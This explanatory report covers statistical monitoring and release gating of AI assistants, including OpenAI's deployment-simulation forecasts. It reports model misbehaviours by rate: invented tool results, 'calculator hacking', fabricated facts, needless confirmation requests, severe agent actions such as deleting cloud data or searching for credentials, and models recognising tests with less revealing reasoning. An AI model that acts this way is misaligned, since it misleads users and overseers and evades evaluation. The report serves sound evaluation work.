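*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean result can be weak evidence that a fault has become rarer. A safety report might say that a fault has become half as common, falling from 1 in 1,000 prompts to 1 in 2,000. AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, has 520 items. A clean run on all of them is 77% as likely at the old rate as at the new one, so it hardly favours either. By contrast, 299 clean results are enough to reject a fault rate of 1% at the 5% level.

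For rare faults, Kaur suggests using a test that better separates safe versions from unsafe ones. In a hypothetical example, a skilled tester makes an unsafe version fail 90% of the time and a safe one only 10%. One pass on that test gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts on which the fault occurs once in 1,000. A test that almost every version fails, safe or unsafe, would give almost no evidence, even with a high success rate at producing failures.

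### Charts for a slow decline

A behaviour can also get worse so gradually that no single comparison shows it. Suppose the assistant's developer scores 400 independent eligible sessions each week, standardised to a fixed mix. The rate starts at 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points from week to week. Then small edits to the system prompt and the search tool begin to lower it.

The Shewhart chart, the simplest kind of control chart, plots each week's rate against limits three standard deviations either side of the baseline, here 74% and 86%. A point outside the limits raises an alarm. Because the alarm depends on one point at a time, six low readings in a row do not trigger it if each is within the limits.

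A cumulative-sum chart adds the shortfalls together. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) credits the method to a 1954 paper by Page. Each week the developer takes three steps:

1. Subtract the week's rate from the baseline and divide by the standard deviation. A week at 77% is 1.5 standard deviations short.
2. Subtract an allowance of 0.5, so that ordinary small shortfalls don't pile up, and add the result to the running sum.
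3. If the sum is below zero, reset it to zero. If it is above 5, raise an alarm.

| Week | Rate | Shortfall (standard deviations) | After the 0.5 allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 80.5% | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 79.5% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 79.0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 78.0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 78.5% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
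| 8 | 77.0% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 77.5% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 76.5% | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 11 | 76.0% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 5.25 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in week 11. By then the rate has never fallen more than 2 points from one week to the next, and it is still above the 75% that would trigger a review. If it kept falling by half a point a week, it would reach 75% in week 13 and pass the Shewhart limit only in week 16. The running sum was last at zero in week 5, which roughly dates the start of the decline, so the developer should look first at what changed around then.

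The allowance is usually half the shift that the developer wants to catch quickly, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of readings before an alarm in either direction:

| True shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
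| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With weekly readings, either chart gives a false alarm about once in seven to nine years, though a developer who charts dozens of behaviours will see false alarms much more often. The Shewhart chart would take 44 weeks on average to detect a lasting drop of 2 points, while the cumulative sum would take 10. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large, sudden drops, so people often run both. After fixing a problem, the developer can restart the sum at 2.5 instead of zero. If the fix didn't work, the sum will then catch a one-standard-deviation shift in about 6 readings on average instead of 10.

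These figures assume independent readings and a correct standard deviation. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that each interaction in a stream may depend on earlier ones. The formula for independent sessions gives the assistant a standard deviation of 2 points, but holidays, news and server changes may push the actual week-to-week standard deviation to 3. The Shewhart limits would then be two actual standard deviations from the baseline, and false alarms would come about every 22 weeks. It is safer to estimate the standard deviation from a run of past weeks in which nobody changed anything.

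Alarm limits tuned on one model may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested rules for detecting a decline within long conversations, tuning them on GPT-4o mini and applying them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum rule caught the decline in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule caught more, but raised false alarms in up to half of the conversations that had no decline. In some conversations, quality had begun to fall at the first turn, so the turns used to define normal behaviour were already part of the decline.

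## Estimate a candidate's rates before release

Control charts need live traffic, and a candidate has none, so its developer has to forecast its rates. A fixed panel helps, but it covers only what its authors thought of, and models recognise most tests. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays recent conversations with the candidate in place of the current version. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

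1. Draw a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current version. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
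4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each one, and count. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, run the same graders on live traffic. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how far off the forecasts were.

The invented assistant's developer can use its existing log of 10,000 sessions, 500 of which contain a false premise. The developer cuts each of the 500 off after the message that contains the premise, removes the user's personal details, and has both the candidate and the current version reply. No user sees these replies. Because both versions answer the same prompts, the comparison is paired, and 500 paired prompts are about enough to detect a 5-point change.

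The prefixes should be as recent as possible, since rates also change between releases. Williams and colleagues sampled from long stretches of each deployment and later concluded that the newest data might have worked better.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from deployments of the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, including hate, help with violent crime and false claims about tool use. They already had the live results for the older models. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the following day.

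For a release decision, the simplest thing to predict is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's panel of difficult prompts, which covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Nine kinds over three model changes give 27 cases:

| Real change in the live rate | Cases | Replay predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted it |
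|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Three of the panel's six misses in the top row concern extremism, where the panel had saturated and so predicted no direction. The researchers counted that as wrong. On the other ten cases, the replay was right nine times and the panel seven, so part of the replay's advantage is that it doesn't saturate. When the real change was small, neither method did much better than chance.

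OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecast rates. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 turns would mean a real rate of 15 or 6.7. That is useful for rare faults, but it doesn't show that a replay is precise enough for the 5-point rule. None of the behaviours tracked in GPT-5.4 occurred in more than about 0.3% of turns, whereas the invented assistant fails to correct 20% of false premises. If that 20% were a forecast and off by up to a factor of 1.5, the true correction rate could be anywhere from 70% to 87%. The error may well be smaller for such a common behaviour, because chance matters less, but the study did not test one.

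### Forecasts that missed

A developer could skip the replay and assume that the candidate will behave like the current version. For GPT-5.4, this assumption did about as well as the replay. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this difference to a fixed bias in the simulation, which reduces accuracy most where little has changed. The split is of limited help before release, because nobody yet knows which behaviours will change.

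These six behaviours show the range, in cases per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
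| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would become less than half as common, and they rose by a fifth. It predicted a fall in calculator hacking too, where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Calculator hacking instead rose, to 21 times the forecast rate. A release gate based on these forecasts would have recorded both increases as improvements.

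The evidence that the replay beats the difficult prompts is also weaker than the headline suggests. In the final analysis, the replay estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the panel's estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts from 6 March were the only ones registered before GPT-5.4's release, and they did not significantly beat either alternative.

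Calculator hacking is also the main evidence for the audit in step 3. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common fault, found in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, an audit of live traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit reliably detects any fault with at least ten examples in the sample of about 700,000 conversations, this result rules out new faults that occur in more than roughly 3 in 100,000 conversations.

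### Find out where the error comes from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users send the new version different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it on conversations from its own users:

forecast / live rate = (forecast / replay on its own traffic) × (replay on its own traffic / live rate)

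The first ratio on the right reflects the change in prompts, and the second reflects the simulated environment. Suppose the developer forecast that the invented assistant would leave 24% of false premises uncorrected. After release, a replay on its own traffic gives 25%, but the live rate is 30%. The prompts account for a factor of only 1.04 and the environment for 1.2, so the developer should examine the simulated search tool before blaming a change in users' questions.

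For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so one accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

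A developer can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the current version on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5. For disallowed content, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most errors were consistent with chance. For misaligned behaviour, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large for chance to explain.

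The same card forecasts changes by comparing one replay with another. Suppose the invented assistant corrects 80% of false premises in live use but only 77% in a replay, because the stored search results are out of date. The candidate scores 74% in a replay. That is 6 points below the live figure, enough to send it to review, but only 3 points below the assistant's replay score. Comparing the two replays is fairer if the stale results hurt both versions equally.

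In July 2026 this method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the risk. It used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of behaviours tested, so about one in ten unchanged behaviours would appear to have changed.

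The last step is checking the forecasts, and developers can easily lose the chance to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts in April with a warning that some had significant biases. By July the company had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's live rates. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old graders and filters until it has run them at least once on the released version's traffic.

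### Whether the model can tell

A replay is also meant to give a model less reason to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 guess which transcripts came from tests. They also searched the tested model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any thoughts about grading or oversight.

| Source of the session | Copy judged it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
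|---|---|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The live conversations it misclassified as tests mostly involved schoolwork or users trying out the model's abilities. Replayed traffic scores slightly lower than live traffic on all three measures. A commenter on Williams and colleagues' forum post attributes the difference to tool errors and other surprises, which can lead a model to treat a conversation as a possible test.

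The match was less close for a newer model in a harder setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, so Astra could have suspected a test in more than 9.6% of the tasks.

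### Replay an agent without giving it real tools

A coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and network services. If the candidate had access to the live systems, it could do the damage that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI staff.

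To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real ending of a session beside a simulated one. At first the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. They had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so later models are a fairer test. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with a newer judge, the figure was about 42%.

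The best evidence that these replays predict a model's behaviour in use comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the replay, it took severe actions more often than GPT-5.5. Severe actions are ones that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When staff began to use the model, OpenAI's monitoring found increases of similar size.

Astra was forecast to do better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In 54,218 replayed tasks, it received 34 flags for severe actions, compared with 73 for Sol. The standard error of the difference is about √(34 + 73), or 10 flags, so the gap of 39 is unlikely to be due to chance. Excluding every task in which either model said it suspected a test widened the relative gap slightly, from 53% to 57%. Although the total fell, flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. OpenAI also cautions that its staff use Codex differently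 from outside customers, so these rates are a weak guide to the public release.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has recent private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations as prefixes, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Estimates from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but an auditor could not base a release decision on it alone.

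In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. They forecast behaviours whose rates span four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to its live rate, although those conversations came from older models that had never done it. An auditor can therefore use old conversations to find a fault that is new to the model under test.

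The estimates are weaker for agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misaligned behaviours, which include these six, so the finding that agent errors are larger is more reliable than the factor of 37. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

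Public prefixes allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of them through 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday conversations may reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, or that Petri's total score may mostly reflect everyday faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

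### What a replay misses and a live trial can show

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a rate of exactly 1 in 200,000, a replay of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases. By the rule of three, a replay of that size with no cases rules out only rates above about 1 in 67,000 with 95% confidence. Replays could measure rarer behaviours if they sampled more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and weighted them down afterwards, but Williams and colleagues leave that for later work.

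A replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show whether a candidate that corrects a false premise would back down when the user insists. The old version wrote the assistant's earlier replies, and the candidate might have taken the conversation in a different direction. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but that offers limited reassurance about behaviours that build up over a long conversation, such as reinforcing a delusion.

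Old conversations also don't cover new uses. If the candidate comes with a tool for reading medical scans, for example, the old conversations contain no questions about scans.

A small live trial covers both gaps. The developer randomly assigns a few users to the candidate and the rest to the current version over the same period. Those users reply, argue and try new things, and the tools are real, but any fault in the candidate also affects real people. Detecting a 5-point drop takes about 1,000 eligible sessions per version, which requires about 20,000 sessions in total with the candidate. If the candidate's correction rate is 75%, it will leave false premises uncorrected in 250 of the eligible sessions, 50 more than the current version would.

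For faults like deleting a user's files, even a few cases may be too many. A trial of this size is also worse than a 200,000-message replay at finding rare faults, because the replay has ten times as many replies as the trial has sessions. It therefore makes sense to run the replay first and begin a trial only if the replay shows no serious problem.

Developers often start with a selected group instead. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, and it initially restricted access to GPT-6 Astra even among its own staff. Such groups can report faults that no replay would find, but they are not a random sample of users, so developers cannot use their sessions to estimate rates for the public.

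A staged rollout exposes users in the same way, but only after the developer has approved the release. A trial before approval exposes them while the candidate is still supposed to be withheld. The written rule should therefore specify who may authorise a trial, how many users it may include, and what result ends it early.

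## Choose the drop that triggers a review

Whatever method a developer uses to estimate a candidate's rates, someone has to decide in advance which result should trigger a review. For the invented assistant, it is a drop of 5 percentage points. Other kinds of threshold lead to very different decisions when there are few sessions.

### Five forms of threshold

| Form | Example for the assistant | Who has to prove something | With few sessions |
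|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute floor | Review if the rate is below 75% | Nobody: the measured score decides | Luck decides, in either direction |
| Drop in points | Review if the rate falls by 5 points or more | Nobody: the measured drop decides | Luck decides, in either direction |
| Relative change | Review if uncorrected premises become 1.25 times as common | Nobody: the measured ratio decides | Luck decides, most of all for rare behaviours |
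| Statistical test | Review if the drop is statistically significant | Whoever suspects harm | Nearly every candidate passes |
| Non-inferiority | Review unless the data rule out a drop of 5 points or more | Whoever wants to release | Nearly every candidate goes to review |

An absolute floor is the easiest threshold to write because it needs no data from the previous version. Langfuse's guide *LLM regression testing* (2026), from a company that makes software for monitoring and testing language model applications, recommends a floor somewhat below the current score, for example 0.8 when the baseline is 0.88. This allows for normal variation, but it also permits a loss of 8 points, and the permitted loss grows if the model improves and the floor stays the same. If the assistant rises to 90%, a floor of 75% would let the next version score 15 points lower without a review. Floors are better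 for requirements that don't depend on the previous version, such as valid output formatting.

The non-inferiority rule comes from drug trials. Under the FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a trial starts from the assumption that the new drug is worse than the old one by at least a margin the sponsor set in advance, and the data have to disprove it. Similarly, a candidate version of the assistant avoids review only if the upper end of the 90% interval for its drop is below 5 points.

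The number of sessions changes what each rule does. This table gives the smallest observed drop that sends a candidate to review when the previous version scores 80%:

| Sessions per version | Drop in points | Statistical test | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 13.2 | Any result short of an 8.2-point gain |
| 400 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 4,000 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

With 50 sessions per version, an observed drop of 13 points doesn't trigger a review under the statistical test. With 4,000 sessions, a drop of 1.5 points does, though it may be too small to matter. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, requires a drop to be both statistically significant and larger than a set size. This prevents reviews over very small drops, but large drops can still be missed when there are few sessions.

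Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how much the burden of proof affects release decisions. In their example, a candidate is truly 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. A rule that blocks the candidate only if the data show a drop beyond the tolerance would release it 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority rule, which requires the data to rule out such a drop, would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

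The rules were also tested on simulated candidates with 32 measures, one of which was 0.2 points past its tolerance of 2. The first rule released 99.7% of these candidates, the non-inferiority rule released 2.6%, and a rule that compared the observed drop with the tolerance released 41%. Most of those releases would have done little harm because the faulty measure was so close to its tolerance, so the 20-point example is more worrying.

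A non-inferiority rule also fails good candidates. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits and tested them with a tolerance of 3 points and only 35 to 37 images per digit. Every candidate failed, including some that were slightly more accurate on average than the old model, so the old model was never replaced. For the invented assistant, with 400 sessions per version, a non-inferiority rule would send 45% of unchanged candidates to review. Reducing that to 20% would take about 800 sessions.

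Labelling only the cases where the two versions disagree makes such a rule less work to apply. Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that two classifiers that give different answers on 3% of inputs can't differ by more than 3 points in accuracy, so a drop of more than 5 points can be ruled out without any labels. In replayed tests, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. However, the method doesn't cover open-ended replies scored by a judge, which is the kind the assistant gives. Two versions will word almost every correction differently, even when both are right.

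Poor measurement also helps a candidate version pass. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. Grader error also makes two versions of a model look more alike, so a developer should correct for it before applying a non-inferiority rule.

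### Points for common behaviours, ratios for rare ones

A 5-point limit is too loose for a fault that occurs in 0.1% of sessions, since the fault could become fifty times as common without triggering a review. A ratio is more useful. If a doubling triggers a review, the limit is 0.2%.

A ratio is too loose a threshold for common behaviours. The assistant leaves 20% of false premises uncorrected, and a doubling rule would not trigger a review until it left 40%. Ratios also depend on whether the developer counts the wanted or the unwanted outcome. If correct answers fall from 98% to 96%, that is a relative drop of about 2%, but wrong answers have doubled from 2% to 4%. The written rule should therefore apply the ratio to the unwanted outcome.

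Ratios are unstable when cases are few. If a developer expects 10 cases from each version, the candidate will show at least twice as many as the old version about 8% of the time by chance. With 40 expected cases, that happens well under 1% of the time. A ratio rule therefore needs either a sample large enough to yield a few dozen cases or a minimum count that must also be met. For the rarest and most serious faults, a single confirmed case can trigger a review.

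### How often the 5-point rule gets it wrong

Suppose the developer scores 400 fresh eligible sessions from each version and reviews any observed drop of 5 points or more. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points. The chance of a review depends on how many standard errors separate the true drop from the 5-point limit. A true drop of 8 points is one standard error above the limit, so it triggers a review 84% of the time.

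| True drop (points) | Chance of a review |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 10 | 95% |

As with a significance test, a true drop equal to the review limit goes unreviewed half the time, whatever the sample size. The developer therefore has to decide whether 5 points is the observed drop that starts a review or the largest true drop that users should have to accept. If 5 points is the largest acceptable true drop, the review limit must be lower. To catch a true 5-point drop 80% of the time with 400 sessions, the developer has to review every observed drop of 2.5 points or more, and 19% of unchanged candidates will be false alarms. With 1,000 sessions, the limit can be 3.4 points and the false-alarm rate falls to about 3%.

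### Twenty measures, one gate

A developer rarely watches only one behaviour. With 20 independent measures, each starting at 80% and each with the 5-point rule and 400 sessions, the chance that an unchanged candidate triggers at least one review is

1 − (1 − 0.0386)²⁰ ≈ 54%

In practice several measures often come from the same sessions and rise and fall together, which lowers the figure. Even so, people who review half of all harmless candidates will soon stop taking reviews seriously. These are the main remedies:

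| Rule | Unchanged candidate goes to review | True 8-point drop in one measure goes to review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 measures, 400 sessions, 5 points | 54% | 84% |
| The same with 1,000 sessions | 5% | 94% |
| A second sample of 400 must also show a 5-point drop | 3% | 71% |
| 3 primary measures at 5 points, 17 secondary at 8 | 15% | 84% if primary, 50% if secondary |
| 3 primary measures only | 11% | 84% if primary, none if secondary |

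(The last column ignores false alarms from the other measures.) Larger samples are the only remedy that improves both columns, so they should come first if the developer can run the extra sessions. A confirming sample takes fewer sessions, because only the measures that crossed the threshold need one, but it can miss a real fault that the first sample caught. Making the confirming sample larger than the first reduces that risk. With 1,000 sessions per version in the second round, the rule catches 79% of true 8-point drops instead of 71%.

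When sessions are limited, requiring stronger evidence of a drop in secondary measures is a sensible compromise. The primary measures should be the few whose decline would do the most harm, and the developer has to name them beforehand. Otherwise, the developer could call any measure secondary after it drops.

Zhang and colleagues show that if a non-inferiority rule requires a candidate to pass on every measure, the chance of releasing one with an excessive drop stays below 5% however many measures there are, with no correction for multiple tests. However, a good candidate has more chances to fail as measures are added. If the rule instead looks for proof of harm, the usual correction makes each alarm harder to trigger. In their simulation, the share of harmful candidates released under the corrected rule rose from 92.7% with one measure to 99.7% with 32.

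Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, tested a gate on real logs from SharpInsight, their team's business-analysis agent. They split its 1,136 users at random into two halves, 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any alarm was false. A test that treated turns as independent and set the limit at two standard errors raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Seven independent measures would do so in about 28%, so most of the excess probably comes from heavy users whose turns resemble each other.

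The pair then calculated the errors by user instead of by turn and used half of the splits to set a separate limit for each of the seven measures. On the other half, the gate raised a false alarm 4.5% of the time. All the splits drew on the same users, so the rate could be higher with new users.

Next, Ren and Ahn planted faults in the logs of one half of the users to find the smallest fault that the gate would catch 80% of the time. For failed turns, it was a rise of 3.2 points, which nearly doubles the normal rate of 3.6%. For users having to repeat a request, it was a rise of 18.1 points. The gate rarely raises false alarms, but at SharpInsight's level of traffic it reliably catches only large faults. Any developer can run both tests on an existing log before relying on a gate.

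### The slow slide

A rule that compares each candidate only with the version before it can miss a gradual decline. Suppose the assistant's score falls from 80% to 77%, 74%, 71% and 68% over four successive candidates. With a 5-point threshold, the rule would never trigger a review, even though the score fell 12 points in total.

With 400 sessions per version, noise will sometimes trigger a review anyway. If every comparison uses fresh sessions, all four candidates still pass about 30% of the time. Comparing each one with an anchor version, here the original at 80%, makes the decline hard to miss:

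| Release | True rate | Chance of review against the previous version | Chance of review against the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% | 63% |
| 3 | 71% | 26% | 91% |
| 4 | 68% | 27% | 99% |

Non-inferiority rules have the same weakness. The FDA guidance notes that a trial can satisfy the margin and still show that the new drug is worse than the existing one. If that drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the losses add up, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep.

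Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the effect for diagnostic software with a 5-point margin. Each proposed update alternately lowered sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points. Under a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version, about nine updates passed on average, and sensitivity and specificity both fell from 79% to 72%. When an update had to pass the comparison with every earlier approved version, about one passed and both measures stayed near 78%.

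Using the first version as a fixed anchor also kept both rates near 78% in that simulation, but it failed in another where the software improved for a while before its updates began to alternate between better and worse. Once the software was much better than the first version, almost any update passed the comparison with it, and accuracy ended about 5 points lower than under the stricter policies. An anchor therefore has to move up when a new version proves better, and it should never move down. Feng, Emerson and Simon similarly use a benchmark that only a version shown to be better can replace.

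*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up on the same problem, cautions that these guarantees hold only while the data keep coming from the same distribution, so even a good anchor has limits. A fixed panel meets that condition much better than live traffic does. Zhang and colleagues mention another remedy, a total allowance that each release draws down. Under a 5-point allowance, a release that loses 3 points leaves 2 for all later versions.

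*OmniPilot* (2026) describes software that predicts how fast language models will run on different hardware. Its gate accepts a new prediction model if the error rises by no more than 0.5 percentage points. In the one update the paper reports, the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%, which is within the limit. Part of that rise may reflect harder cases, because the data grew between the two measurements. A second rise of the same size would also pass, even though the total increase would then be 0.6 points.

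The choice of reference also matters in regulation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU's code for general-purpose models relaxes some publication duties for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". Under such a rule, if a company could always compare a new model with the one before it, safety could decline slightly with every release and each model could still qualify.

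### Set the margin before the candidate exists

The 5 points should come from somewhere. One approach is to find the drop at which a review pays for itself:

break-even drop = cost of a review / (harm per point of drop × share of the harm that a review prevents)

Suppose the assistant will receive 100,000 false premises before its next replacement, and the developer values the harm of leaving one uncorrected at $2 on average. Each percentage point of drop causes $2,000 of harm. If a review costs $10,000, including the delay, the break-even drop is 5 points when the review would prevent all of the harm and 10 points when it would prevent half. If the questions are medical and the harm is $20 per uncorrected premise, the break-even drop is half a point for a review that would prevent all of the harm. No sample in this section could reliably detect a drop that small, so the developer would need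 far more sessions or a review of every candidate.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) separates failures that a company can cost, such as a refund issued by mistake, from those with no sensible price, such as disclosing sensitive personal data. It puts a hard cap on the second kind, however much is saved elsewhere. A release rule can likewise set an absolute limit on severe faults and keep the margin for the rest.

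The cost of a needless review also affects how sure the developer should be before calling one. If the data give a probability *p* that the candidate is unacceptably worse, a review is worthwhile when

*p* × cost of a missed fault > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless review

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an IT consulting firm uses on systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate estimates the probability that a candidate is more than 3 points worse, calls for a review at 50% by default and blocks the release at 80%. A 50% review threshold is right only if a missed fault and a needless review are equally harmful. If a missed fault is nine times as harmful, the threshold should be 10%.

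Zeloni and colleagues' stricter setting starts reviews at 40%. In simulations where every pass rate fell by 5 points, it still released 33% of candidates with 20 test cases and 22% with 200. It also held back 49% of unchanged candidates with 20 cases and 24% with 200. The default setting protected users no better than a simple rule that acts when the observed drop exceeds 3 points. The stricter setting's advantage therefore came from reviewing more readily, and a developer could get much of it by lowering the limit in a simpler rule. Developers could also easily copy the method's handling of missing evidence, which leads to a review or a verdict of "not evaluable", never to a pass.

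Past variation limits how small the margin can be. If null tests show that two samples of one version often differ by 5 points, a 5-point rule will mostly detect noise. It is better to collect more sessions than to widen the margin to 8 points, because a 5-point drop is just as harmful under the wider margin. If collecting more sessions is impossible, the margin can be widened with a written note that the gate will miss drops smaller than 8 points.

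All of this has to happen before anyone sees the candidate's results. If a candidate scores 5.4 points lower a week before launch, somebody will find a reason why 6 points is the better limit, or why the hardest medical questions shouldn't count. Each argument may be reasonable, but nobody would have looked for it if the drop had been 4.4 points. The written rule should also limit the number of attempts, because a candidate that is tested repeatedly will eventually pass.

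### Published gates

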